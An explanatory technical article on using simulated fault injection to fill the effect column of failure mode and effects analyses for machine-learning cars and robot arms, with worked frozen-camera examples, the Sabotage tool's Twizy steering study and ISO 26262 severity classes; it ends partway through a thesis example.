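# Fault injection in simulation as a source of failure effects for machine-learning vehicles and robots

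## Failure mode and effects analysis and the problem of judging effects

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, before a product goes into service, how each of its parts can fail and what effects each failure would have. Engineers go through the design part by part and fill in a table with one row for each way a part can fail, then rate the rows to rank them by urgency. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, NASA's contractors used versions of it in the 1960s, and car makers adopted it in the 1970s. Automotive suppliers still use it routinely.

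Failure mode and effects analysis depends on someone knowing the effects of each failure. An experienced engineer usually knows them for a brake hose or a window motor. When a trained neural network determines how a car or robot behaves, the engineer can describe what a broken sensor does to the image but often has little idea what the machine will do next. Researchers have therefore turned to fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault or an error into the system, usually in a simulator, and record what happens. The recorded outcome replaces the expert's estimate in the effect column.

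### What a row contains

Take the forward camera of an automated car. The row below, set on its side to fit the page, is illustrative, ratings included.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Image signal processor of the forward camera (the chip that turns raw sensor readings into a picture) |
| Failure mode | Sends the same picture again and again: the camera "freezes" |
| Cause | A defective memory chip stops the picture from refreshing |
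| Effect | The car does not react to a vehicle braking ahead and hits it |
| Severity (1–10) | 9 |
| Occurrence (1–10) | 3 |
| Detection (1–10) | 6 |
| Product of the ratings | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 |

A failure mode is a specific way in which a part stops doing its job, and its cause is whatever made the part fail that way. Engineers rate severity by the worst credible consequence, occurrence by how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection by the chance that the problem slips past tests and monitors, so a high detection rating is bad. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number and traditionally work on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

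Multiplying the ratings has a known flaw. The ratings only give an order (an 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad), so a row rated 9, 2 and 5 scores 90 and ranks below a row rated 4, 5 and 5, which scores 100, even though the failure in the first row may kill someone. The handbook that the US and German automotive industry associations, AIAG and VDA, issued together in 2019 replaces the product with an "action priority" that engineers look up.

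The same handbook lists seven prompts for the failure mode column: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts the list to systems with learned components and adds "early". The frozen camera is hard to classify in this scheme. If the stale picture counts as wrong content delivered on time, the failure is a partial function. If it counts as right content delivered late, the failure is an intermittent function or no function, depending on the length of the delay. Campean and colleagues advise against using the consequences to settle such cases, because engineers would then be judging the mode and its effect at the same time.

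The effect column causes more trouble. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the handbook's row for an electric window, in which a bent carrier for the motor's carbon brushes occasionally makes the motor connect the wrong coils. The motor then turns too slowly and weakly, an effect rated severity 6. Anyone who knows motors can follow the row from left to right. Younus and colleagues also report problems in other analyses, where teams find failure modes and causes by brainstorming, which lets in bias, and entries become speculative when a technology has no failure history.

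Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out an FMEA of a forward vehicle camera, covering its lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and signal processor. They recorded effects only at the camera's output, as either an altered image or no image. They left out the risk ratings because they had no reference data to derive credible ones from. To compensate, they ran experiments on image-based software.

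### From fault to error to failure

Fault injection needs exact terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined the ones that most engineers in the field still use. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

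In the camera, the defective memory chip is the fault, the stale picture held in memory as if it were current is the error, and the failure occurs when the camera sends that picture out. The chain then repeats one level up. For the software that receives the picture, the camera's failure is an external fault, which causes an error (a wrong position for the car ahead), and so on until the vehicle brakes late. Each level can have its own FMEA row. The lower row's failure mode becomes the cause in the row one level up, and the lower row's effect becomes the higher row's failure mode.

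An injected error often disappears before it affects the behaviour of the vehicle or robot, which is called masking. Avizienis and colleagues explain that an error may never become a failure because the system contains redundancy, intended or not, or because the wrong value is never used or is overwritten first. A camera that freezes for a single frame is an obvious candidate for masking, since the next good frame replaces the bad one. An FMEA row has one cell for the effect and no natural way to record that a fault usually has none.

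### Limits of a system in which nothing has broken

A network can also misread an unusual scene when all the hardware and code work as built. Of the two relevant standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar. Hardware damage, miscalibration and software errors are faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262, whereas fog, rain and glare are conditions that trigger a performance limit. The paper nevertheless calls all of them faults because each one corrupts the sensor output, and its software injects all of them, so the person running the simulation follows the same procedure for both kinds.

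The difference shows up in the occurrence column. A memory chip has a failure rate in the classical sense: a supplier can run thousands of them on a bench and count failures per hour, with no road in sight. A network that misses a pedestrian in odd lighting has no such rate, since it will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same picture, and how often that happens depends on where people drive. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a safety analysis of a driving planner, makes the dependence explicit: insufficiencies of this kind lead to hazards only in particular driving scenarios, some of them unknown when the analysis begins. (Software bugs sit uneasily between the two groups. ISO 26262 counts them as faults, yet they too recur whenever the triggering conditions do.)

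Quantitative assessment is still possible. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that ISO 26262's approach of resolving every error found in testing does not suit perception. For example, no current system can guarantee that it will detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, so they estimate how often the system fails to do so.

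Their worked example uses simplified numbers. Three sensors of different types meet 1,000 representative pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. With so few misses, Werling and colleagues do not take the raw fraction; they add one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives miss probabilities *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails to brake if at least two miss:

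*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors missing independently of one another. Werling and colleagues assume this only for a first analysis, and weather that blinds a camera may well weaken a lidar too. The result can go into an occurrence column, but it is measured in misses per encounter and holds only for the mix of encounters in the sample.

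### Where a fault can enter

How far an engineer can trace an error by hand depends on how the designers divided the system. In a modular driving stack, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a prediction module estimates where those objects will go, a planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Every value passed between these modules has a meaning, so a tester can falsify it directly, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from the list.

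Campean and colleagues analysed a smaller system of similar design, in which a camera feeds a learned module that reads speed-limit signs and passes the limit and the distance to the sign to the cruise control. Either output can be wrong while the other is right. Errors in reading signs can also have nearly opposite effects. Drivers of such cars complain of harsh braking after the software reads a limit that is too low, and of speeding after it misses a sign.

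An end-to-end driving network maps camera images to a path, or directly to steering and braking, without producing a list of objects. The driving agent in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations is close to this design. It takes one small image and the current speed and returns five points to drive through, which a conventional controller follows. Since there is no object list from which to delete a pedestrian, a tester can interfere only with the image, the numbers inside the network, or the resulting path.

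Some robots now run on a similar policy, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs arm and gripper movements. If the camera freezes, the arm keeps reaching for where the cup used to be. The effects to look for include dropping an object, hitting a person nearby, or only leaving the task unfinished. Many robot arms can safely stop in place, unlike a car in the fast lane.

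### One frozen camera, several effects

To simplify the calculation, we can assume that the car with the frozen forward camera has no other sensor. It follows another car at the same speed, 20 metres behind. At the instant the picture freezes, the car in front starts braking at 6 m/s² and continues until it stops. The follower keeps its speed because the frozen picture still shows a car 20 metres ahead, and it brakes as soon as the picture refreshes.

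| Speed of both cars | Length of the freeze | Follower's braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 s | 6 m/s² | Stops 6 m short |
| 50 km/h | 2 s | 6 m/s² | Hits the car at about 35 km/h |
| 25 km/h | 2 s | 6 m/s² | Stops 6 m short |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 6 m/s² | Hits the car at about 19 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 9 m/s² | Stops 3 m short |

When both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the follower's speed multiplied by the length of the freeze, and the follower crashes if that distance exceeds the original gap. The last two lines differ only in what the car does after the fault ends. The two collisions, at 35 and 19 km/h, might also fall into different severity classes.

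Other changes in the situation matter as much. If the freeze ends a moment before the car in front brakes, it has no effect. A long freeze may pass unnoticed on an empty straight road, but in a bend the car steers by lane markings it has already passed. If the image freezes just as another car cuts in close ahead, the vehicle could brake hard for a car that has since moved away and risk being hit from behind. Adding a radar changes most of these outcomes. "Collision, severity 9" is a fair entry for some of these situations and a poor one for the rest, but an expert who has to write a single entry can only pick one situation or settle on the worst. Comparing such entries directly with simulation can show how wrong they are in practice.

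### Open loop, closed loop and the golden run

In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded data to the system and score its output, but the output does not affect the data that follow. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, so a car that drifts to the left receives pictures taken from further left. The frozen-camera calculations need a closed loop because they depend on where the car is when the picture returns.

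Ceccarelli and Secci ran both kinds of test with the same library of camera failures. In the open-loop test, they altered images from KITTI, a public collection of road scenes recorded from a car, and gave them to six object detectors. In the closed-loop test, they ran their driving agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and altered every image before it reached the agent. They tested each of 17 failure settings in 150 runs in a simulated town with 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A run ended when the car arrived, collided or ran out of time.

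A scratched or broken lens affected detection and simulated driving differently. Most of the detectors tolerated most of the broken-lens images. One of them, FastBox, averaged 83% on a standard detection score, against about 87% on clean images. In the simulator, however, the broken lens was among the five failures with the worst driving results, so a good detection score did not guarantee good driving. The comparison is imperfect because the driving agent is a different network that uses smaller images, and the simulation used only one broken-lens pattern.

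When the image was entirely black, the agent still completed some of the straight-road runs by driving ahead with nothing in the way. An FMEA row that lists collision as the effect of total image loss would be wrong for those runs and right for many others. Some runs also failed without a crash, because the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never set off again.

To tell whether a fault caused an effect, a tester compares the injected run with a golden run, which is a simulation without the fault. Ceccarelli and Secci made 150 golden runs and used the same random seed throughout, so that vehicles and pedestrians started from the same places each time. The golden runs included four collisions, all on the longest routes with several turns, which the driving agent caused without any camera failure. Runs with a single dead pixel had five collisions, which is hardly distinguishable from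 the four in the golden runs.

### What "dynamic" means

Writers call FMEA "dynamic" for different reasons. Younus and colleagues use the word for an analysis that software keeps current with operational data, as opposed to a document that goes out of date as the design changes. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock (2026) review 95 papers, call for "dynamic risk assessment" of AI-driven factory systems, and list intelligent fault injection as a separate need.

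Here, a dynamic FMEA is one in which engineers observe effects over time in simulation and can recompute them when the design changes. Field data may improve its occurrence ratings, but an FMEA that only uses field data is not dynamic. For example, if a manufacturer replaces the perception network, its engineers inject the same faults into the same scenarios again. The effects listed in the FMEA may change even though the camera, its failure modes and their causes are the same.

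## How an injected fault becomes a row in the table

Engineers can recompute the effect column after every design change only if a computer can repeat most of the steps that fill it. In 2017 a team at Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, published such a procedure together with Sabotage, a tool that automates much of it. *Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicle Functions by Simulation-based Fault Injection* (Juez, Amparan and colleagues, 2017) applies the procedure to lateral control, the part of an automated car that steers. The simulator drove a Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, round an urban curve at a constant 45 km/h. The design had no safety mechanisms yet, because the team wanted to find out which ones it needed. *Early Safety Assessment of Automotive Systems Using Sabotage Simulation-Based Fault Injection Framework* (Juez, Amparan and colleagues, 2017) describes the same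 case more fully.

### From a failure mode to a fault list

The procedure begins like any FMEA, by listing the system's functions and the ways each can fail. Lateral control has three functions. The behavioural planner chooses a path, using the car's position from a differential GPS receiver (satellite positioning with a correction signal). The trajectory controller calculates how much to steer to stay on that path, and the steering function turns the wheels. For both the controller and the steering, the team listed two failure modes, omission (the function does not act when it should) and commission (it acts when it should not). For the planner, they listed unwanted outputs.

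"Omission" is too vague to simulate, because the next component still reads some value from the signal. The engineer has to choose a fault model, a rule for how the value changes. The Sabotage tool has a library of generic ones: omission, frozen, delay, invert, oscillation and random. Tecnalia's *Sabotage* (2018), a plain-language account by the tool's lead author, suggests choosing among them by thinking of typical failures such as "too high", "too low" and "too late".

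Choosing the value to inject takes judgement. In the team's printed code, an omission is a signal stuck at its last value, which is the same as a freeze. A steering command that drops to zero would also be an omission, but it would straighten the wheels instead of holding them at an angle. *Fault Injection Testing MIL*, a guide from the automotive simulation and testing standards body ASAM, gives an example in which a cruise control's distance sensor fails. The test car follows 40 metres behind a lead car that accelerates to 40 km/h. Two seconds after the lead car reaches that speed, the tester overwrites the measured distance. The engineer has worked out from the sensor's electrical behaviour that a dead sensor would probably output either 0 or "not a number", so the test runs once with each value. A script then checks whether the car braked too hard.

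To measure how often engineers model faults correctly, Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, modelled 13 faults in the motor control of an electric bicycle. They used Simulink Fault Analyzer, a commercial tool with eight ready-made fault behaviours. An expert who designs the controller accepted seven of the models and found small inaccuracies in the other six. For all eight sensor faults, the team had to ask the expert whether the fault should start at a set time or when some condition was met, such as the motor passing a certain speed.

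Once the engineer has a fault model, the remaining choices go into a fault list: which signal to corrupt, what triggers the fault and how long it lasts. Juez and colleagues give these entries as an example:

| Component | Target signal | Fault model | Duration | Trigger (position on the curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential GPS | X, Y position | Frozen at last value | 100 ms | 15 m, 20 m |
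| Differential GPS | X, Y position | Delay | 120 ms | 18 m, 24 m |
| Steering | Steering command | Frozen at last value | 80 ms | 15 m, 20 m |

The team chose the durations at random, in steps of one millisecond, and tried many trigger points along the curve to find the worst ones. The trigger point can determine whether a fault has an unacceptable effect. In an engine simulation described in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a delayed accelerator pedal signal had no unacceptable effect during the first 120 seconds of the drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds it made the engine speed violate its safety requirement.

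### The saboteur and the two runs

Sabotage injects a fault by inserting an extra block, called a saboteur, into the model at the target signal. It generates this block from the fault list and a code template. For a frozen value, the saboteur passes its input through unchanged until the car reaches the trigger position. It then holds the current value for the fault's duration before passing the live input again. Sabotage does not modify the controller, so any change in the car's behaviour comes from the corrupted signal.

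The engineer next describes the driving situation (location, road, weather, traffic, speed, manoeuvre and people at risk) and picks a matching scenario from a catalogue. Juez and colleagues judged city driving in flowing traffic to be the most critical situation for lateral control, and simulated it in Dynacar, which models vehicle dynamics. Several earlier tools injected faults into a model of the software alone, which shows that a steering command is wrong but not how the car responds or how soon.

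The engineer must also choose which signals to record. The team recorded the lateral error (how far the car is to the side of its planned path), the yaw rate (how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis), and whether the steering signal had reached the end of its range. The tool simulates the golden run, then the faulty runs, and compares the recorded signals.

### Deciding when the car is out of control

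Almost any fault makes some difference to the recorded signals, so the engineer needs a limit beyond which the difference counts as a failure. Juez and colleagues based theirs on the room a car has in its lane:

maximum lateral error = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2 = (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 m

A car in the centre of the lane touches the lane marking when it has drifted by half the difference between the lane's width and its own. The widths used are open to question. The team takes the car to be 1.9 metres wide, but Top Gear's *Renault Twizy 13kW Dynamique 2dr Auto* lists it as 1.396 metres including the mirrors, which would give a limit of 1.05 metres. The larger figure may include a deliberate margin, though the team does not mention one. An earlier study by the same group, *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving* (Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo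 and colleagues, 2017), used a 2.5 metre lane and a 1.19 metre car, which gives a limit of 0.655 metres. A car that drifted 0.7 metres would fail in the earlier study and pass in the later one.

### The effects on the car

The faulty runs gave the team these effects:

| Function | Fault model | Effect on the function | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Frozen out of range | Steering shaft broken | Sudden steering, possible accident |
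| Steering | Frozen at maximum or minimum, or inverted | Large change in steering angle | May roll or spin, with injuries |
| Steering | Frozen at last value | Steering stays at one angle | Leaves the lane |
| Steering | Delay | Late steering | Never on the correct path |
| Trajectory controller | Frozen at last value | Correction does not change | Leaves the lane |
| Trajectory controller | Frozen out of range | Controller at the end of its range | Never on the correct path |
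| Behavioural planner | Frozen at last value | Path not updated | Follows an outdated path |
| Behavioural planner | Frozen at a random value | Path changes abruptly, sudden steering | May spin or roll and leave the lane, with injuries |

The simulation separates cases that a single "steering fails" row would merge. If the wheel sticks at its last angle, the car drifts out of its lane, and if it sticks at full lock, the car may roll over. Some entries did not come from the simulator. A broken steering shaft is a cause, but the engineers put it in the effect column because they took it to be what the fault model represents. In the fuller account, most of the hazards end in "multiple collisions". None of the recorded signals can show a collision, so the engineers inferred the collisions from the lane departures and spins.

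The runs also showed that some rows are not independent. Juez and colleagues classified an unwanted planner output and an unwanted controller output as dependent failures and concluded that the architecture needed a redesign to keep faults from spreading between functions. An FMEA considers one failure at a time, so an engineer reading the table row by row would miss the dependence.

### How long the car can tolerate a fault

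A simulation can also supply the timing of the effect. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Any safety mechanism has to detect the fault and react within that interval. The standard requires engineers to determine the interval but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

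With fault injection, the engineer repeats the run with different fault durations and checks when the car crosses the limit. Juez and colleagues report the most severe fault model for each function:

| Function | Fault model | Fault-tolerant time interval | Distance covered at 45 km/h | Time available to detect and react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Frozen at maximum or minimum | 196 ms | 2.45 m | 70 ms |
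| Behavioural planner | Frozen at a random value | 327 ms | 4.09 m | 155 ms |
| Trajectory controller | Frozen out of range | 400 ms | 5.00 m | 240 ms |

The last column is shorter than the interval because the car needs time to recover after the fault ends. For the trajectory controller, the system has 240 ms to detect the fault and react, and the car needs the remaining 160 ms to come back under control.

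These numbers are uncertain, because the fuller account gives different ones and the team does not explain the differences. In that account, the trajectory controller has 250 ms instead of 400, with 114 ms to react, for the same car, speed and limit. The planner has 123 ms to react instead of 155.

The steering figure of 196 ms does not fit the 0.8 metre limit either. Tyres on dry asphalt can accelerate a car sideways at roughly 10 m/s², which moves it about 0.2 metres in that time. Even if the road curved just as sharply the other way, the car would be no more than 0.4 metres off its path. Moving 0.8 metres would take about 42 m/s², more than four times the acceleration of gravity. The team names a spin or a roll as the hazard for this row, so the limit on the steering signal or the change in yaw rate probably ended the interval before the car had drifted far. The 196 ms is therefore probably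 not the time until the car leaves its lane.

The intervals still led to design decisions. Since a backup would have to take over the steering within 70 ms, Juez and colleagues concluded that the car needs a second steering system and must keep steering after a fault. For the other two functions, they considered it enough to reduce what the car does and return control to the driver. The reduced mode must then hold the lane until the driver takes over. In the earlier study, the same group assumed this takes about one second, during which a car at 45 km/h covers 12.5 metres. Once the safety mechanisms are in the model, the engineer can run a second round of injections to check that they react in time.

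### What changes when the part is learned

The controller in the Twizy study is a fixed control law with no learned component. It calculates the steering correction *C* from the lateral error *e*, the angular error *a* (how far the car points away from the path) and the curvature *c* of the path:

*C* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂*a* + *K*₃*c*

The three weights *K* are constants, so if the lateral error freezes at 0.3 metres, an engineer can calculate by hand that its contribution to the correction freezes at 0.3 *K*₁, whatever the road or weather. The simulation helped work out how the car moves in response, which is hard to do by hand.

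Some of the results would still hold with a learned controller. When the steering is stuck at full lock, the controller's output doesn't reach the wheels, so the time until the car spins depends on the car, its speed and the road. But the time available to react could change, because it depends on how well the controller recovers once the steering works again.

Evidence from robots suggests that a temporary fault can cause a learned policy to fail at its task even after the fault ends. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes simulations in which a learned policy controlled a robot arm with one locked joint, then continued after the joint was released. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished its task, apparently because the arm was by then in positions unlike those in the training data.

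The choice of fault model also has consequences that an engineer could not calculate in advance. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two learned robot policies either a black or a frozen image from one of their two cameras. When the wrist camera failed at the start, the π0.5 policy completed 21.3% of its tasks with a black image and none with a frozen one. With the frozen image, the robot also displaced other objects in 42.7% of runs, against 5.3% with the black one, and pressed on something with sustained high force in 36% of runs, against none. An FMEA row that says only "camera image lost" would leave out this difference. The trigger mattered as much. When the image froze only after the gripper had closed on the object, the policy completed 69.3% of its tasks.

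The effects of a freeze also came late. For the first 20 control steps, about one second, the policies sent almost the same movement commands as with a working wrist camera, so an engineer who watched only that second would have recorded no effect. Between steps 50 and 79, the direction of their commands was unrelated to the normal direction.

Retraining can also change a row. When the wrist image went black after the grasp, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs if it received the robot's joint positions, while a version trained without them dropped it in 28.7%. Suh and colleagues repeated part of the study on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. Every run with a failed wrist camera was again unsuccessful, but a freeze did not consistently push the joints towards their limits, as it had tended to do in simulation.

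A learned system can fail without any injected fault, so the engineer has to compare rates over many runs instead of relying on a single golden run. The π0.5 policy failed in about 5% of the runs with working cameras, and Ceccarelli and Secci's driving agent had collisions in its golden runs. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early tool that takes this approach. The tool injects faults into the sensor inputs, the driving network and the hardware, and reports traffic violations per kilometre, the share of completed trips and the time until the first violation.

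### The same procedure on a robot arm

Tecnalia and its partners extended Sabotage to robots in the eITUS project, part of the EU-funded RobMoSys programme for robot software. *Design-Time Safety Assessment of Robotic Systems Using Fault Injection Simulation* (Juez Uriagereka, Amparan and colleagues, 2019) applies Sabotage to a controller that makes the tip of a robot arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. This controller is also a fixed calculation.

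In the RobMoSys workflow, the FMEA comes first and determines the injections. A safety engineer draws the controller as a set of connected components in a modelling tool and fills in an FMEA for them in the same tool. The engineer then uses the failure modes in that table to write a fault list, which sets the location, start time, duration and fault model of each injection. A script adds the saboteurs to the input and output ports of the components and generates the faulty version of the software. The engineer runs the original and faulty versions in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator, and compares the recorded signals.

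The limit is a safety requirement linked to the failure mode. In RobMoSys' *eITUS Safety View for Papyrus4Robotics*, for example, the arm must not move faster than 0.25 m/s. An engineer can check this against the recorded speed without assuming lane or vehicle widths. The engineer only sees what happens for the faults on the list, so RobMoSys' claim that the method can exhaustively explore all possible behaviours of a design is too strong. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Papyrus/customizations/robotics/eitus*, the tool generated code for OROCOS, a framework for real-time robot control, and left support for the newer ROS 2 to a later revision.

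A saboteur changes a signal, but some robot failures are mechanical, so the injector in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) changes the simulated robot itself. It alters properties such as motor strength and joint constraints to reproduce failures such as a loose joint or a dead actuator, and it works with both conventional motion plans and learned policies. *Alpha* (2026) describes an injector for robot arms that take instructions from a large language model. It wraps around the robot software without changing the controller or the prompts. In the *Alpha* tests, both controllers coped with delayed perception because the gripper had enough tolerance to grasp the object anyway, but offsets in the arm's geometry prevented both from placing it correctly. The language model may also word its plan differently each time, so a changed plan is not necessarily an effect of the fault.

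### Which entries still need an engineer

Here is the steering row from the Twizy study with the origin of each entry:

| Entry | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Function and failure mode | Steering acts when it should not | Engineer |
| Fault model | Frozen at maximum or minimum | Engineer, from a library |
| Scenario | Urban curve, 45 km/h, keeping the lane | Engineer |
| Limit for loss of control | Lateral error and steering range | Engineer |
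| Effect | Car may spin or roll | Simulation, in the engineer's words |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | 196 ms | Simulation, given the limit |
| Design response | Second steering system | Engineer, from the interval |
| Occurrence rating | None | Needs failure data; injection cannot supply it |

The engineer also has to turn the effect into a severity rating, which requires a further rule.

The limit needs the most scrutiny, because the simulated effect and interval both depend on it. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can record the start of a fault exactly but commonly judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100 from distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and road conditions, and ending the interval when the score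 passes a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but someone still has to set the threshold for each combination of malfunction, situation and type of harm.

Language models can now do part of the preparation. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, fine-tuned one to write a test program from an ordinary driving scenario and a specification of the fault (its type, activation and severity). They estimate that this takes 10 minutes per type of fault, compared with 12 hours by hand. For a modular driving stack, 96% of the programs compiled and 93% of those ran. The engineer still writes the specification, and the training relied on test runs that engineers prepared by hand.

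The training also biased the tests toward harmful faults, because Yuan and Kurdahi kept a test only if the fault visibly degraded the driving. When it did not, the feedback to the model could include a request for a more severe fault or a different start time. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but an engineer who filled an FMEA effect column from such tests would rarely see masking and would overestimate how often a fault of the original severity does harm.

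## Reading severity from a simulated run

The log of a simulated run lists the position and speed of each vehicle, person or robot joint at every time step. To rate severity, an engineer reduces the log to one or two numbers, called outcome measures, and then applies a rule that assigns a rating to each range of values. The choice of measures and the choice of rule can each change the rating of the same run.

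### What to measure

The simplest outcome measure is whether the vehicle hit anything, but it doesn't distinguish near misses from safe runs. In the earlier frozen-camera example, two cars are 20 metres apart at 50 km/h, both braking at 6 m/s². Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed.

| Length of the freeze | Collision | Smallest gap | Shortest time to collision | Collision speed |
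|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20 m | Gap never closes | – |
| 1.0 s | No | 6.1 m | 1.5 s | – |
| 1.4 s | No | 0.6 m | 0.4 s | – |
| 1.5 s | Yes | 0 | 0 | 11 km/h |
| 2.0 s | Yes | 0 | 0 | 35 km/h |

The 1.4-second freeze uses up almost the whole safety margin, but an engineer who records only collisions would log it as "no effect", the same as the golden run. If the following car could brake at only 5.5 m/s², perhaps because the road is damp, the same freeze would end in a collision at 11 km/h. The smallest gap and the time to collision both show the near miss. Both are zero in any collision, however hard the impact, so only the collision speed distinguishes a bump from a serious crash.

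The smallest gap can also raise false alarms, since a car that passes 0.6 metres from a parked van in a narrow street is driving normally. Time to collision can miss danger, since a car that follows 5 metres behind another at 130 km/h has no finite time to collision as long as both keep the same speed. The fault injector DriveFI avoids this by subtracting the car's stopping distance from the free distance ahead, and calls the result the safety potential. Lane departure, which Tecnalia used for the Twizy, can be measured without another road user in the scenario, but the harm depends on what is beside the lane.

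For a robot arm, the equivalent of the gap is the distance between the tool and a person. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Gazebo to simulate a seven-joint arm drilling or welding a workpiece with two human hands nearby. In each run they corrupted the position reading of one joint with either a bias (a constant offset) or random noise. They recorded a safety violation whenever the tool came within 0.2 metres of the centre of a hand. They ran each task 50 times with a bias and 50 times with noise.

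| Fault | Task | Recorded samples | Samples with the fault active | Samples in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Welding | 107,138 | 13,301 | 1,402 |
| Bias | Drilling | 102,682 | 13,564 | 1,092 |
| Noise | Welding | 86,705 | 14,187 | 0 |
| Noise | Drilling | 86,415 | 12,690 | 0 |

The bias often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly and swing towards a hand. With noise, the path planner usually could not find a path until the noise stopped, so the arm waited and sometimes skipped a step such as drilling a hole. The noise fault is harmless if severity is measured only by distance to the hand, but the arm still fails to complete its task, and a missing hole may matter a great deal in the finished product. An FMEA of the arm therefore needs to measure both distance and task completion.

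The counts are of sampled moments in the log, so one long intrusion produces many of them. The 1,402 violations in welding could come from a few of the 50 runs or from most of them, so readers can't calculate from the table how likely a bias is to endanger a hand. The fixed limit of 0.2 metres also gives the same result for a tool that moves slowly past a hand and one that swings at it.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

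Car makers already have a scheme for rating the harm that a malfunction could do. ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis before the detailed design begins, in which engineers rate each hazardous situation on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers or others involved can avoid harm |
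| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90 to 99% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal | 1 to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

The severity classes are based on probabilities. A crash belongs in S3, for instance, if the chance of a critical or fatal injury exceeds 10%. Exposure measures how common a driving situation is, such as following another car closely, not how often the part fails. If the fault causes danger as soon as it occurs, engineers use the share of driving time spent in that situation. If the fault stays hidden until the situation arises, as with an emergency brake that has failed silently, they use how often the situation arises, and E4 then means "on almost every drive".

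The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strictly the manufacturer must develop the function. The standard gives the level in a matrix, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower sum, or a class of zero, means ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

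ISO 26262 does not include a conversion from these classes to the 1-to-10 severity ratings of an FMEA, so a team that wants to use the classes in an FMEA has to agree on its own conversion.

### Classes from simulated driving

Sini's doctoral thesis at the Polytechnic of Turin, *Novel Validation Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived severity and controllability from simulations of a cruise control with emergency braking. In the simulated fault, the system stopped requesting braking force without warning the driver. Sini took 12 scenarios from European and US test procedures, all with one car approaching another on a straight road, and ran them in CarMaker, a commercial vehicle simulator. The simulated driver never braked. Without the fault, the system avoided the crash in all 12 scenarios.

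A script then read two numbers from each log and looked up the classes:

| Speed difference at impact | Severity | Time until the crash | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21 km/h | S0 | 4 s or more | C1 |
| 21 to 26 km/h | S1 | 3 to 4 s | C2 |
| 26 to 36 km/h | S2 | Under 3 s | C3 |
| 36 km/h or more | S3 | | |

Sini calls the second number time to collision too, but he measures the time that actually passes between the start of the hazardous situation and the crash. The idea is that a driver with more than four seconds to notice the problem will almost always brake. (The thesis prints the controllability limits in the wrong order, but the results follow the order above.)

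Sini set exposure to E4 for every scenario, because simulation cannot supply it and a lower class would have needed statistical evidence. Four of the results show how the classes combine:
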